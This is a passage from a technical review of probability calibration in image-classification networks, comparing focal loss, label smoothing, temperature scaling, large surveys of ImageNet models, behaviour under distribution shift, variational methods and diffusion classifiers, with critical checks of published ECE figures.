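−(1 − p)^γ · log p

where p is the probability of the true class. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary NLL. A larger γ makes training pay less attention to images that the network already classifies confidently. With γ = 3, the push on the weights of the last layer is 13% stronger than with NLL when p is 0.2, 62% weaker when p is 0.5, and more than 99% weaker when p is 0.9. Training therefore has little reason to go on enlarging the scores.

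Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, as Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge. In a two-class problem with γ = 3, if the true probability is 90%, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 65%. Focal loss therefore favors underconfident forecasts, and it improves calibration when this bias offsets the overconfidence from overfitting. Mukhoti and colleagues argue correctly that when a training image has a definite label, as in most datasets, the loss on that image is still lowest at the correct answer, but the bias remains where similar images have different labels.

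Their preferred version uses γ = 5 when p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. After temperature scaling, it had a lower ECE than ordinary training in all 11 combinations, though by less than 0.1 percentage points in three of them. Before scaling, it raised the ECE on two-class film reviews from 7.37% to 9.19%, and the fitted temperature of 0.7 shows that the network had become underconfident.

Comparisons between these methods are less stable than one paper's results suggest. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, started from the code and training schedule of Mukhoti and colleagues. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the two groups report these ECEs:

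| Training method | Mukhoti and colleagues | The same, after temperature scaling | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (NLL) | 19.05% | 4.43% (T = 2.3) | 17.85% |
| Label smoothing | 11.02% | 5.89% (T = 1.1) | 4.40% |
| Focal loss | 8.64% | 3.95% (T = 1.2) | 7.80% |
| Mixup | not tested | not tested | 5.40% |

The figures for ordinary training are close to each other and to the 16.53% reported in 2017, so the overconfidence is easy to reproduce. But focal loss did better than label smoothing in one study and worse in the other. Different smoothing strengths or random starts could explain this, since Ni and colleagues used a single random seed. The experiments reliably show that each method can correct severe overconfidence, but they don't establish which is best.

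Ni and colleagues also propose a method that replaces only the final classifier. After training a network as usual, they freeze the earlier layers and train a small new classifier, switching off a random selection of its connections in each epoch. This cut the ResNet's ECE from 17.85% to 1.44%. Because the earlier layers were frozen, reducing the overconfidence did not require changing what the network had learned about images. The success of temperature scaling had already suggested this.

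### A network with too many corrections

Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, trained a network to sort photographs of the retina into cataract, diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and normal. The model combines a convolutional network with a transformer and runs on ordinary hardware. It classified 93.8% of 633 test images correctly, but its average confidence was only 65.1%. Its ECE of 28.9% is much larger than that of any overconfident network in the 2017 study, and nearly all of it is due to underconfidence.

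The training combined a focal loss with γ = 2, label smoothing of 0.1 and mixup. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy say that the smoothing and the focal loss "may be associated" with the underconfidence, but they did not train versions without them. Their loss formula makes this explanation quite convincing. With four classes and smoothing alone, the loss on a training image is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of 92.5%. With focal loss alone, it is lowest at 100%. With both, it is lowest at about 70%, ignoring the small differences in weight between classes. The highest probability the network gave to any class on the test images was 71.6%.

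Experiments that vary one factor at a time miss this kind of interaction. Focal loss weakens the reward for confidence on the correct class, while the smoothed labels still reward some probability on the other three, so together they lower confidence much more than either would alone. If a clinic sent every case with confidence below 80% to a physician, it would send all of them, including the 165 cases of diabetic retinopathy that the network identified without error. Temperature scaling with a T below 1 would probably correct most of this underconfidence, and the authors suggest it, but they did not test it.

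### Equal accuracy, unequal confidence

All the corrections so far aim at average confidence over a whole test set. Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, used a method from the psychology of perception to test whether confidence follows accuracy when the images themselves change. In one task, two striped patterns tilted in opposite directions overlap, and the network has to report the tilt of the one with the higher contrast. Raising the contrast of the stronger pattern makes the task easier and raising that of the weaker one makes it harder, so the researchers could raise both together to make the images more vivid while accuracy stayed at about 70%. For a small four-layer network, the contrasts were 0.2 and 0.168 in the faintest condition and 0.6 and 0.575 in the most vivid.

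The researchers trained 25 copies of each of three networks (the four-layer network, the 19-layer VGG-19 and the 50-layer ResNet-50) and tested every copy on 1,000 images per condition. In this task and two others that involved tilt, all three networks became more confident as vividness increased, but their accuracy did not change. People show the same effect in tasks of this type. In another task, about colours, the networks again became more confident, whereas people become less confident.

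Average confidence was above 90% in most conditions. Temperature scaling lowered it from 96.8% to 73.7% in the four-layer network, from 96.4% to 78.3% in VGG-19, and from 98.2% to 74.8% in ResNet-50. The differences between faint and vivid images remained.

This happened because, in more vivid images, the average scores for the two answers lay further apart but also varied more from image to image, and the two effects cancelled for accuracy. Suppose, as a simplification, that vividness doubles every score. The network's answers stay the same, but an image whose chosen answer led by 1, giving a confidence of 73%, now has a lead of 2 and a confidence of 88%. The vivid images would need twice the temperature of the faint ones. A single temperature fitted to both kinds falls between the two, leaving the network overconfident on vivid images and underconfident on faint ones. In a two-class network,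 a single temperature also cannot change which of two images gets the higher confidence.

The researchers chose these images to be hard. The networks were right at least 89% of the time on the broader range of images they had trained on, so some of the overconfidence at 70% accuracy comes from that selection. The selection does not explain the differences between conditions that were equally hard. A correction that makes a network calibrated on average can therefore leave it miscalibrated on recognisable groups of images, and a low ECE on the whole test set would not reveal this.

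## Surveys of many trained image networks

The networks that Guo and colleagues found overconfident in 2017 are now old designs. Researchers have since measured calibration in hundreds of newer image networks, most of which other groups had already trained and published. Several newer families are well calibrated and some recent networks are underconfident, so these surveys do not support a general rule that more accurate networks are more overconfident.

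### 180 networks in 2021

Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 networks from 16 families (a family is one basic design, usually in several sizes). Two of the families, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, do not rely on convolution. Both cut a picture into patches. Vision transformers relate the patches to each other with attention, a mechanism from language models, while MLP-Mixers pass them through simpler layers. The researchers fitted temperatures on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and computed the ECE on the other 40,000, with 100 equal-mass bins.

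Vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and the large ResNets of the BiT family were all accurate and well calibrated compared with the networks of 2017. After temperature scaling, the BiT networks were calibrated about as well as the ResNets reported by Guo and colleagues, so most of their advantage came from their average confidence. The transformers and Mixers remained better calibrated than BiT networks of the same accuracy.

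Within most families, the larger networks were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues had found when they added layers and filters. For example, one large vision transformer had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. Minderer and colleagues compared the two by assigning a fixed penalty to setting aside a low-confidence prediction and a larger penalty to each error. The larger transformer had the lower total penalty at every combination of penalties and referral rates they tried, because its 76 fewer errors per thousand pictures outweighed the 0.007 difference in ECE.

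### Does more pretraining improve calibration?

Most of these networks are pretrained on a large collection of images before they learn the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a 50-layer network was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. For a wider 101-layer network it was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, with no steady trend. They also trained BiT networks themselves, first varying the number of images with the number of training steps fixed, then varying the number of steps with the number of images fixed. The number of images had no consistent effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

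Part of each of these ECEs is noise. With 400 pictures in each bin, a perfectly calibrated network that is right 80% of the time can have an expected ECE as high as 0.016, although it will be lower if its confidence varies a lot from picture to picture. The three nearly identical figures for the smaller network therefore rule out a large effect of pretraining data, but noise could hide a small improvement.

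*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a study of 326 ImageNet networks, reached a different conclusion. It compared groups of similar networks with and without pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k collection. Average calibration error was 0.0026 with this pretraining and 0.0048 without it in 14 convolutional designs, and 0.0027 and 0.0046 in 16 transformers. Each figure is the geometric mean of the ECE and the adaptive calibration error, rather than the ECE alone. The adaptive error is tiny because it averages over all 1,000 classes. One cannot tell from a lower score which of the two errors fell.

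Both results can be right, because Minderer and colleagues based their firmest claim on networks after temperature scaling, while Hesse and colleagues measured the networks as published. If pretraining mainly brings average confidence closer to accuracy, temperature scaling would remove most of the difference. Pretraining would then mainly help people who use a network without correcting it, rather than those who have labelled data for fitting a temperature.

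### Underconfident networks

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three established networks (a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer) with three newer ones. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, is a convolutional design that borrows features from transformers. The other two, BEiT and EVA, are transformers that began by learning to fill in hidden parts of pictures. All three were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The ECEs below use 15 equal-mass bins:

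| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

ConvNeXt's calibration error is larger than the 0.063 that Guo and colleagues measured for a DenseNet on ImageNet, but ConvNeXt is underconfident, whereas the DenseNet was overconfident. If all of ConvNeXt's error is underconfidence, its average confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling removes most of the error, as it did for the older networks.

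Hekler and colleagues see a trade-off in which newer networks are more accurate but less well calibrated. Six networks are too few to establish this, and ConvNeXt no longer shows the trade-off after temperature scaling, when it is ahead on both accuracy and calibration. Pretraining data alone cannot explain the underconfidence, because the established vision transformer was also trained on the larger version of ImageNet.

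Label smoothing is a more likely cause. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their survey trained with label smoothing, was strongly underconfident. To test the connection, they trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of smoothing and found that more smoothing lowered confidence. Before temperature scaling, the networks with some smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how badly the test pictures were corrupted. After temperature scaling, the network without smoothing was best at every level of corruption. Mukhoti and colleagues also found that smoothed networks did worse after temperature scaling. Hekler and colleagues did not retrain ConvNeXt, BEiT or EVA, and list network design, pretraining data, augmentation (altering the training pictures) and regularization as possible causes.

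### Why damaged pictures can lower the ECE

Networks usually become less accurate on blurred, noisy or otherwise unfamiliar images, and their confidence falls by less than their accuracy. This makes overconfident networks more overconfident, but at first it brings an underconfident network's confidence closer to its accuracy.

Hekler and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. As severity increased, the older networks' ECE rose and the newer networks' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of 10,000 test pictures collected in the same way as the original, the newer networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original pictures, and the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

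Temperature scaling can then do harm. It raises an underconfident network's confidence to match its accuracy on clean pictures, which uses up the margin that would have offset the effect of the damage. Suppose, in an invented example, that the correction adds seven percentage points to average confidence everywhere:

| Pictures | Accuracy | Confidence before correction | Confidence after correction |
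|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 79% | 86% |
| Moderately damaged | 70% | 66% | 73% |
| Severely damaged | 50% | 49% | 56% |

The correction removes a seven-point gap on clean pictures and makes little difference on moderately damaged ones, but on severely damaged pictures it turns a one-point gap into a six-point one. Temperature scaling affected EVA similarly, increasing its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. The more elaborate corrections that Hekler and colleagues tried also left EVA worse calibrated than no correction did.

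An ECE that falls as shift becomes more severe is weak evidence that a network handles unfamiliar images well. Minderer and colleagues made this point about EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which they describe as biased towards a high level of shift. After they temperature-scaled every network on clean images, ECE rose with severity in all families, including this one.

The newer networks seem to have some advantage. Hekler and colleagues found that the newer networks' confidence drifted less relative to accuracy, and that after correction they still had a lower ECE than the older networks, even under severe shift. In the 2021 survey, the ECE of vision transformers and Mixers also rose more slowly with corruption than that of other families, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones. The comparison on ImageNet-A is less fair, because its photographs were chosen for being ones that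 a 50-layer ResNet gets wrong, so a ResNet of that kind is bound to look overconfident on them.

It may be possible to fit a correction that still works under such changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, added a small number of unrelated pictures of textures to the data they used to fit each correction. For single networks, this was the most effective way to improve calibration under shift, whichever correction they used. It often made calibration worse on familiar pictures, as expected if it works by lowering confidence in general. *TrustMix* (2026) proposes a correction that needs only familiar data. For both a 152-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, this correction had the lowest ECE, or tied for the lowest, on the most severe level of ImageNet-C. Other methods had better NLL in some cases, so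 it is not yet clear that its probabilities are better overall.

### Medical pictures

Results from ImageNet may not apply to other kinds of pictures. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four networks trained on ImageNet (a ResNet, ConvNeXt, a vision transformer and BEiT) on four medical datasets: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and scans of the retina. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers.

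The difference in accuracy makes the difference in calibration harder to interpret, since a network that makes fewer mistakes has less room to be overconfident. The breast dataset is also small, with only 780 pictures for training, validation and testing together. If 150 of them were test pictures, each of the 15 bins would hold ten, and a perfectly calibrated network with 90% accuracy could have an ECE of up to about 0.07 by chance. The retina dataset has more than 109,000 scans, so its results deserve more weight.

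Hekler and colleagues also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin photographs. This time the ECE rose along with the error rate in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from how the networks were trained, not from their design. That fits the explanation above, because if fine-tuning removed the initial underconfidence, nothing was left to offset the growing overconfidence.

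### Ranking errors and calibration errors

A network's confidence can be badly calibrated and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv examined both calibration and this separation in 484 ImageNet networks in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (2022). They later extended the survey to 523 networks in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023). They measured separation by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

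They illustrate the difference between calibration and ranking with two programs that predict share prices. Program A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Program B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. A has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, while B has an ECE of 0.4 and an AUROC of 1. An investor who acts only on B's predictions at 0.6 never loses. Anyone with past results can also correct B's calibration error by relabelling 0.6 as 1 and 0.4 as 0.

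Across the 523 networks, better ranking tended to go with better calibration, but only moderately (a rank correlation of −0.44 between AUROC and ECE). The correlation was stronger in the 33 ResNets, at −0.74. It was reversed in 28 networks of a transformer family called XCiT, at 0.76, so the XCiTs that ranked their answers better tended to be worse calibrated.

A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it ranks its answers by confidence. The largest EfficientNet-V2 was more accurate overall than one of the smaller vision transformers. But if at least 95% of the accepted answers must be right, the transformer can meet that requirement on the half of the pictures where it is most confident, while the EfficientNet cannot meet it on any share of them.

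Temperature scaling usually improved the ranking as well as the ECE. It cannot do this with two classes, but with many classes confidence also depends on how many rivals share the remaining probability. Suppose one image's top class has a logit 2 above its single serious rival, for a confidence of 88%, and another's has a logit 4 above each of ten equal rivals, for a confidence of 85%. A temperature of 0.5 raises these confidences to 98.2% and 99.7%, reversing their order. The networks whose ranking improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1. Galil and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, the low-compute approximation to a variational weight posterior. It consistently produced a worse ranking than the same network's ordinary softmax confidence.

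Across all the networks in the survey, the correlation of ECE with both accuracy and size was close to zero, which contradicts the idea that either determines calibration. Within single families the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied. Larger and more accurate networks had a higher ECE in DLA, a convolutional family, and a lower one among the XCiTs. Someone who studied only one family could easily have mistaken its trend for a general one.

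### One design, very different results

Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture, particularly the absence of convolution, explained why transformers and Mixers were so well calibrated. Later surveys make this doubtful. Hesse and colleagues compared 46 matched pairs of convolutional networks and transformers and found almost the same average calibration error (0.0048 and 0.0046 on their combined measure). *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer of the same size and accuracy, and found that the ConvNeXt was better calibrated. The ConvNeXt also had the lower ECE at the three other sizes they compared.

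The reported ECEs of networks with the same or nearly the same design differ more than these averages do:

| Network | Reported by | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, base size | Hekler and colleagues | 86.2% | 0.094 |
| ConvNeXt, base size | Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5% | 0.025 |
| Vision transformer, base size | Hekler and colleagues | 81.8% | 0.038 |
| Vision transformer, base size, newer training recipe | Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5% | 0.043 |
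| Vision transformer, tiny | Galil and colleagues | not given | 0.005 |

The choice of bins cannot explain the difference between the two ECE figures for ConvNeXt. With any choice of bins, the ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The network that Vishniakov and colleagues tested must therefore have had an average confidence within 2.5 percentage points of its accuracy. Hekler and colleagues show a reliability diagram with consistent underconfidence, so nearly all of their 9.4-point ECE comes from this gap. The two groups probably used different trained copies of ConvNeXt or prepared the images differently, although both describe a network pretrained on the larger ImageNet and fine-tuned on the standard one.

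The number of bins does matter when differences in calibration are small. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for many BiT networks after temperature scaling. The points fell close to a straight line, but whether it sloped up or down depended on the number of bins. Chance adds more to the ECE of a less accurate network. With 40,000 images and 100 bins, it can add up to 0.016 at 80% accuracy and 0.012 at 90%, so with enough bins the more accurate network looks better calibrated even if the two are equally well calibrated.

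Results for CLIP networks, which learn to match pictures with captions, vary just as widely, so the name of a design is evidently not enough to predict its calibration. CLIP networks can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, without any training on ImageNet labels. Galil and colleagues found them well calibrated. The best, which did have a final layer trained on ImageNet, had an ECE of 0.013, lower than 96% of all the networks in the survey. Vishniakov and colleagues found two CLIP networks overconfident, with ECEs of 0.073 and 0.085. They used copies from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction, and suggest that this is why their result differs from that of Minderer and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's originals. The larger CLIP networks that Vishniakov and colleagues tested, which were trained on about five times as many captioned pictures, had ECEs between 0.017 and 0.031.

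### What finished networks cannot show

Published networks differ in many ways at once. A newer one typically has a new architecture, more pretraining data, heavier augmentation and a longer training schedule, so if it is better calibrated, a survey cannot show which change was responsible. Including more networks does not solve this, because members of a family share most of their training recipe and are not independent evidence. Public collections are also not a random sample of networks, since developers mostly tuned them for accuracy and published the ones that did well.

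Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same architecture and training except for one method. Distillation, in which a network learns from the probabilities of another network (its teacher), improved both ECE and AUROC more than adversarial training or extra pretraining data did. It often helped even when the teacher was much worse on both measures. These matched comparisons are better evidence of a cause than the success of vision transformers as a group. In 2022 the researchers had called the vision transformer by far the best architecture for uncertainty. In the 2023 version, which covered more networks, they limited the claim to transformers from certain training recipes, since others did not excel. They compared the settings of the successful recipes but could not find what distinguished them from the rest. Some of the networks trained with those recipes had no pretraining.

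Training new networks for a survey is even more informative, but it takes more compute. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks, from satellite and wildlife pictures to mammograms, and tested them on data from other places, populations or equipment. For each task they used several architectures and five training losses. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. This advantage held for every loss and every correction applied after training, so neither can explain it. But the pretrained models also differed from the others in architecture and accuracy, so the study does not isolate the effect of pretraining data. The study also found no need for label smoothing or similar losses when calibration is corrected after training.

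Most surveys test one copy of each network, so they cannot measure how much calibration varies by chance between training runs. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical models that combine vision and language, repeated its measurements with different random starts. Calibration was fairly stable for some of the underlying models, such as BioMedCLIP, but varied much more for those based on MedCLIP. *CalArena* (2026) is far larger, with about 2,000 experiments, eight of them on ImageNet. It compares methods for correcting probabilities that a model has already produced. Its results can help a user choose a method, but they do not explain why some networks need more correction than others.

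## Variational and ordinary image classifiers compared

Published networks differ in too many ways for a survey to isolate what a variational model adds, so direct comparisons need models that share an architecture and training data. In such comparisons on images, the variational model has usually had the lower ECE. However, the datasets are small, and most comparisons did not apply temperature scaling to the ordinary network, which removes much of a network's overconfidence with little extra computation. In two of the best-documented comparisons, Variational Classification and Pilot, the improvement did not come from averaging over random codes.

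### The variational information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a principle for deciding how much a network's internal code should retain about the input. It relies on mutual information, I(A; B), which is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. For an input X and a label Y, the best code Z is the one that maximises

I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

The first term rewards a code for being informative about the label, and the second penalizes all the information it retains about the input. With β = 0 there is no reason to discard any information, and with a very large β the best code ignores the input.

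These quantities are infeasible to compute exactly for a deep network, so the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which dates from 2016, maximises a bound:

E[log q(y | z)] − β · E[KL(e(z | x) ‖ m(z))]

Here e(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for one image, q(y|z) is the classifier, and m(z) is a learned distribution of codes over all images. The KL term is called the rate. If the code is a single number and m(z) is a standard normal, a precise and unusual code with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 has a rate of 3.8 nats. A vaguer code with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a rate of 0.8 nats. With β at 0.1, the precise code gives a better value of the objective only if its log q(y|z) is at least 0.3 higher than the vaguer code's.

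A random code can lower confidence because the network averages its class probabilities over several draws. In a two-class problem, log-odds fixed at 2 give a confidence of 88%. If the log-odds instead vary across draws with a mean and standard deviation of 2, the average probability is about 77%.

*Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and Dillon, 2018) compares a VIB network with an ordinary one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Both networks used the same type of convolutional encoder, but the VIB network compressed each picture into a random code of three numbers, while the ordinary network passed 128 features straight to its output layer. Their accuracies were 92.8% and 92.9%. In the reliability diagram, the ordinary network is overconfident and the VIB network is closer to calibrated. The paper reports no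 ECE or NLL, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The two networks also differed in regularization, since the VIB network had only the bottleneck and the ordinary network had none. Weight decay or label smoothing might have improved the ordinary network's calibration just as much. Alemi and colleagues also measured how well each network's uncertainty separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and the AUROC was 91.3% for the ordinary network and 91.2% for VIB. The bottleneck evidently changed the level of confidence much more than the ranking of answers by confidence, and temperature scaling does much the same.

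The paper calls temperature scaling a powerful method and reports that it improved the VIB networks too. But the only temperature-scaled network in its tables has a temperature of 100, which helps to detect unfamiliar inputs but is useless for calibration. At that temperature, a class whose score is 10 higher than each of nine others would get a probability of about 11%. The experiment therefore does not show whether VIB is better calibrated than an ordinary network with a properly fitted temperature.

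### Variational Classification

*Variational Classification* (Dhuliawala, Sachan and Allen, 2023) treats the input to the softmax layer as the code. A softmax layer computes exactly what Bayes' rule would give if the codes of each class followed a normal distribution, with the same spread for every class. Ordinary training does not ensure this. When every training picture has a single label, the loss is lowest if all pictures of a class have the same code. A clear picture of a cat and a doubtful one would then get the same confidence. In practice, the codes of a class do not collapse completely to a single point, which *Variational Classification* attributes to weight penalties, early stopping and the continuity of the network.

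Their method adds a term to the loss that spreads the codes out. Leaving out a part that learns the class frequencies, the loss is

−log p(y | z) + β · KL(q(z | y) ‖ p(z | y))

where q(z|y) is the actual distribution of codes in class y, and p(z|y) is a normal distribution with a learned mean and spread. There is no formula for q(z|y), so the method trains a small extra classifier for each class to tell real codes from draws of the normal distribution. The output of that classifier estimates log(q/p). This adds little computation.

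Dhuliawala and colleagues trained the same architectures with three losses, five times each, and computed the ECE with 20 bins. The middle loss, "class centres only", rewards codes that are likely under the normal distribution but omits the part of the KL term that rewards spread.

| Data and network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, variational | ECE, ordinary | ECE, class centres only | ECE, variational |
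|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.2% | 96.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 93.7% | 93.2% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.3% | 80.3% | 11.1% | 19.6% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 73.2% | 73.4% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 5.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 59.7% | 59.3% | 12.3% | 8.75% | 7.4% |

This is the best-matched comparison on images, since only the loss differs. The full method has the lowest ECE in every row at about the same accuracy. The middle version, which pulls codes towards their class centres without spreading them, made calibration worse on both CIFAR datasets, so the spread seems to matter there.

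The experiment used a deterministic encoder, which gives each picture exactly one code, so it did not test averaging over random codes. With such an encoder, the variational bound equals the log-likelihood of the label. The paper leaves a random encoder to future work. The results support a new way of regularizing an ordinary network, derived from a variational argument.

The theory behind this method also conflicts with the information bottleneck. The bottleneck penalises a code for retaining information about the picture, whereas Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that losing this information is unnecessary and can harm calibration. Yet both methods seem to improve calibration. Both may do so because they penalise codes that have low probability under m(z) or p(z|y), which limits how large the class scores can grow. If so, much of the benefit would come from correcting the scale of the scores,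 as temperature scaling does.

In the same study, Monte Carlo dropout, the low-compute version of a variational weight posterior, had a lower ECE than Variational Classification on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 with dropout, averaged over ten passes, had an ECE of 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on CIFAR-100, where Variational Classification had 5.1%. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was also lower, at 70.1% against 73.4%. The comparison relies on ECE, whereas NLL would show which of the two had the better probabilities overall.

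The main table in Dhuliawala and colleagues' paper has no temperature-scaled network either. They compared their method with one only on corrupted images, where they report that their method had the lower calibration error. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' ResNet to 1.3% and that of Müller and colleagues' ResNet to 2.1%. These were different networks from the ones in the table, but they started out more overconfident and ended up better calibrated.

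### Pilot, a variational model of the activations

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Regularising Deep Networks using Deep Generative Models*, used a variational generative model to train an ordinary classifier. Their method, Pilot, trains a variational autoencoder on the classifier's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The input image counts as the first layer. During training, Pilot sometimes hides all the activations of one layer, uses the autoencoder to fill them in from the other layers, and feeds the result back into the classifier. This is data augmentation applied to the hidden layers as well as the input.

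To make predictions, one can run the classifier alone, or let the autoencoder fill in activations ten times and average the outputs. Willetts and colleagues tested both options on small convolutional networks, along with several other kinds of regularization. The table shows the main results, including the NLL, which most of the other comparisons lack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | NLL | ECE | SVHN accuracy | NLL | ECE |
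|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 63.0% | 3.54 | 30.8% | 84.6% | 1.69 | 12.2% |
| Random noise added to one layer | 64.1% | 4.80 | 19.9% | 85.8% | 1.05 | 6.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.9% | 1.69 | 6.5% | 79.5% | 0.93 | 6.7% |
| Data augmentation | 64.6% | 1.03 | 1.6% | 75.0% | 0.77 | 0.9% |
| Average of all the baselines | 68.3% | 0.96 | 2.5% | 87.0% | 0.51 | 6.0% |
| Pilot, classifier alone | 70.1% | 0.87 | 1.2% | 88.1% | 0.44 | 3.3% |
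| Pilot, average of ten draws | 70.0% | 0.94 | 8.9% | 87.7% | 0.53 | 12.0% |

Pilot had the best accuracy and NLL on both datasets, so its better calibration did not come with a loss in either. It also did better than random noise, which suggests that its learned model of the activations helped more than disturbing them at random would.

But the unregularized network is a very weak baseline. Its NLL on CIFAR-10 is 3.54, worse than the 2.30 it would get by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. Other CIFAR-10 networks were already exceeding 95% accuracy in 2019. Data augmentation with colour shifts, rotations and flips removed almost as much of the calibration error on CIFAR-10 as Pilot did. With 10,000 test images, chance alone can produce an ECE of about 1% at this accuracy, so the difference between augmentation's 1.6% and Pilot's 1.2% means little. On SVHN, augmentation had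 the lower ECE but lowered accuracy by almost ten points, presumably because a rotated or mirrored digit can look like another digit.

Averaging over the autoencoder's draws, which should bring uncertainty into the predictions, made calibration worse. It raised the ECE from 1.2% to 8.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.3% to 12.0% on SVHN. The averaging probably made the classifier underconfident, since a classifier that is already calibrated has no excess confidence to remove. Pilot's benefit therefore came from how it changed training.

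Willetts and colleagues repeated the experiment on fully connected networks, but some of those figures are doubtful. For instance, the table lists a network with batch normalisation that has an accuracy of 57.9% and an ECE of 57.0%. Overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the error rate of 42.1%, so at least 14.9 percentage points would have to come from underconfidence, which is hard to believe of a network with an NLL of 4.55.

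### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion classifier has no softmax layer and simply picks the label under which it predicts the added noise best. To get probabilities, one can put the prediction errors into Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = exp(−L_y) / Σ exp(−L_y′)

where L_y is the error under label y, averaged over many noise levels, and all classes are equally common. If L_y were exactly the negative log-likelihood, these would be the model's true class probabilities.

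In practice L_y is also on the wrong scale. As *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* notes, diffusion models usually train on a version of the variational bound that is reweighted to emphasise some noise levels over others. Programs also often average the squared error over pixels when the bound needs a sum. Suppose the average error per value is 0.0100 for one class and 0.0101 for the other. Used directly, these errors give the first class a probability of 50.0025%. Summed over the 196,608 values in a 256-by-256 colour picture, they differ by 19.7, and the probability exceeds 99.999999%. The predicted class is the same in both cases. A fitted temperature could find a sensible scale in between, but it would not correct the errors that arise when the bound is looser for some classes than for others.

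The most direct claim about the uncertainty of diffusion classifiers comes from medicine. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) compares them with ordinary networks on two balanced two-class problems. One is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the other is to detect melanoma in photographs of skin. Both kinds of model used the same data, but their architectures differed.

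| Type of model | Accuracy, X-rays | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | 90.4% to 91.6% | 93.1% to 94.4% |
| Three transformers | 85.1% to 86.9% | 94.8% to 95.9% |
| Three diffusion models trained or fine-tuned on these data | 84.5% to 86.1% | 90.4% to 94.8% |

Favero and colleagues call the diffusion models competitive. On X-rays, that is fair relative to the transformers, but every convolutional network beat the diffusion models by more than four points. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, did worse than random guessing on both problems until the researchers fine-tuned it on medical images. Each prediction takes 501 noise draws per class and 3.72 seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

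The diffusion classifier counts votes instead of averaging errors. Each noise draw counts as a vote for the label with the smaller error, and the share of votes measures uncertainty. Excluding the 45% of cases where the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model was least certain raised its accuracy from 94.8% to 100% on skin images and from 85.0% to 95% on X-rays. The vote share therefore appears useful for deciding which cases to refer to a physician.

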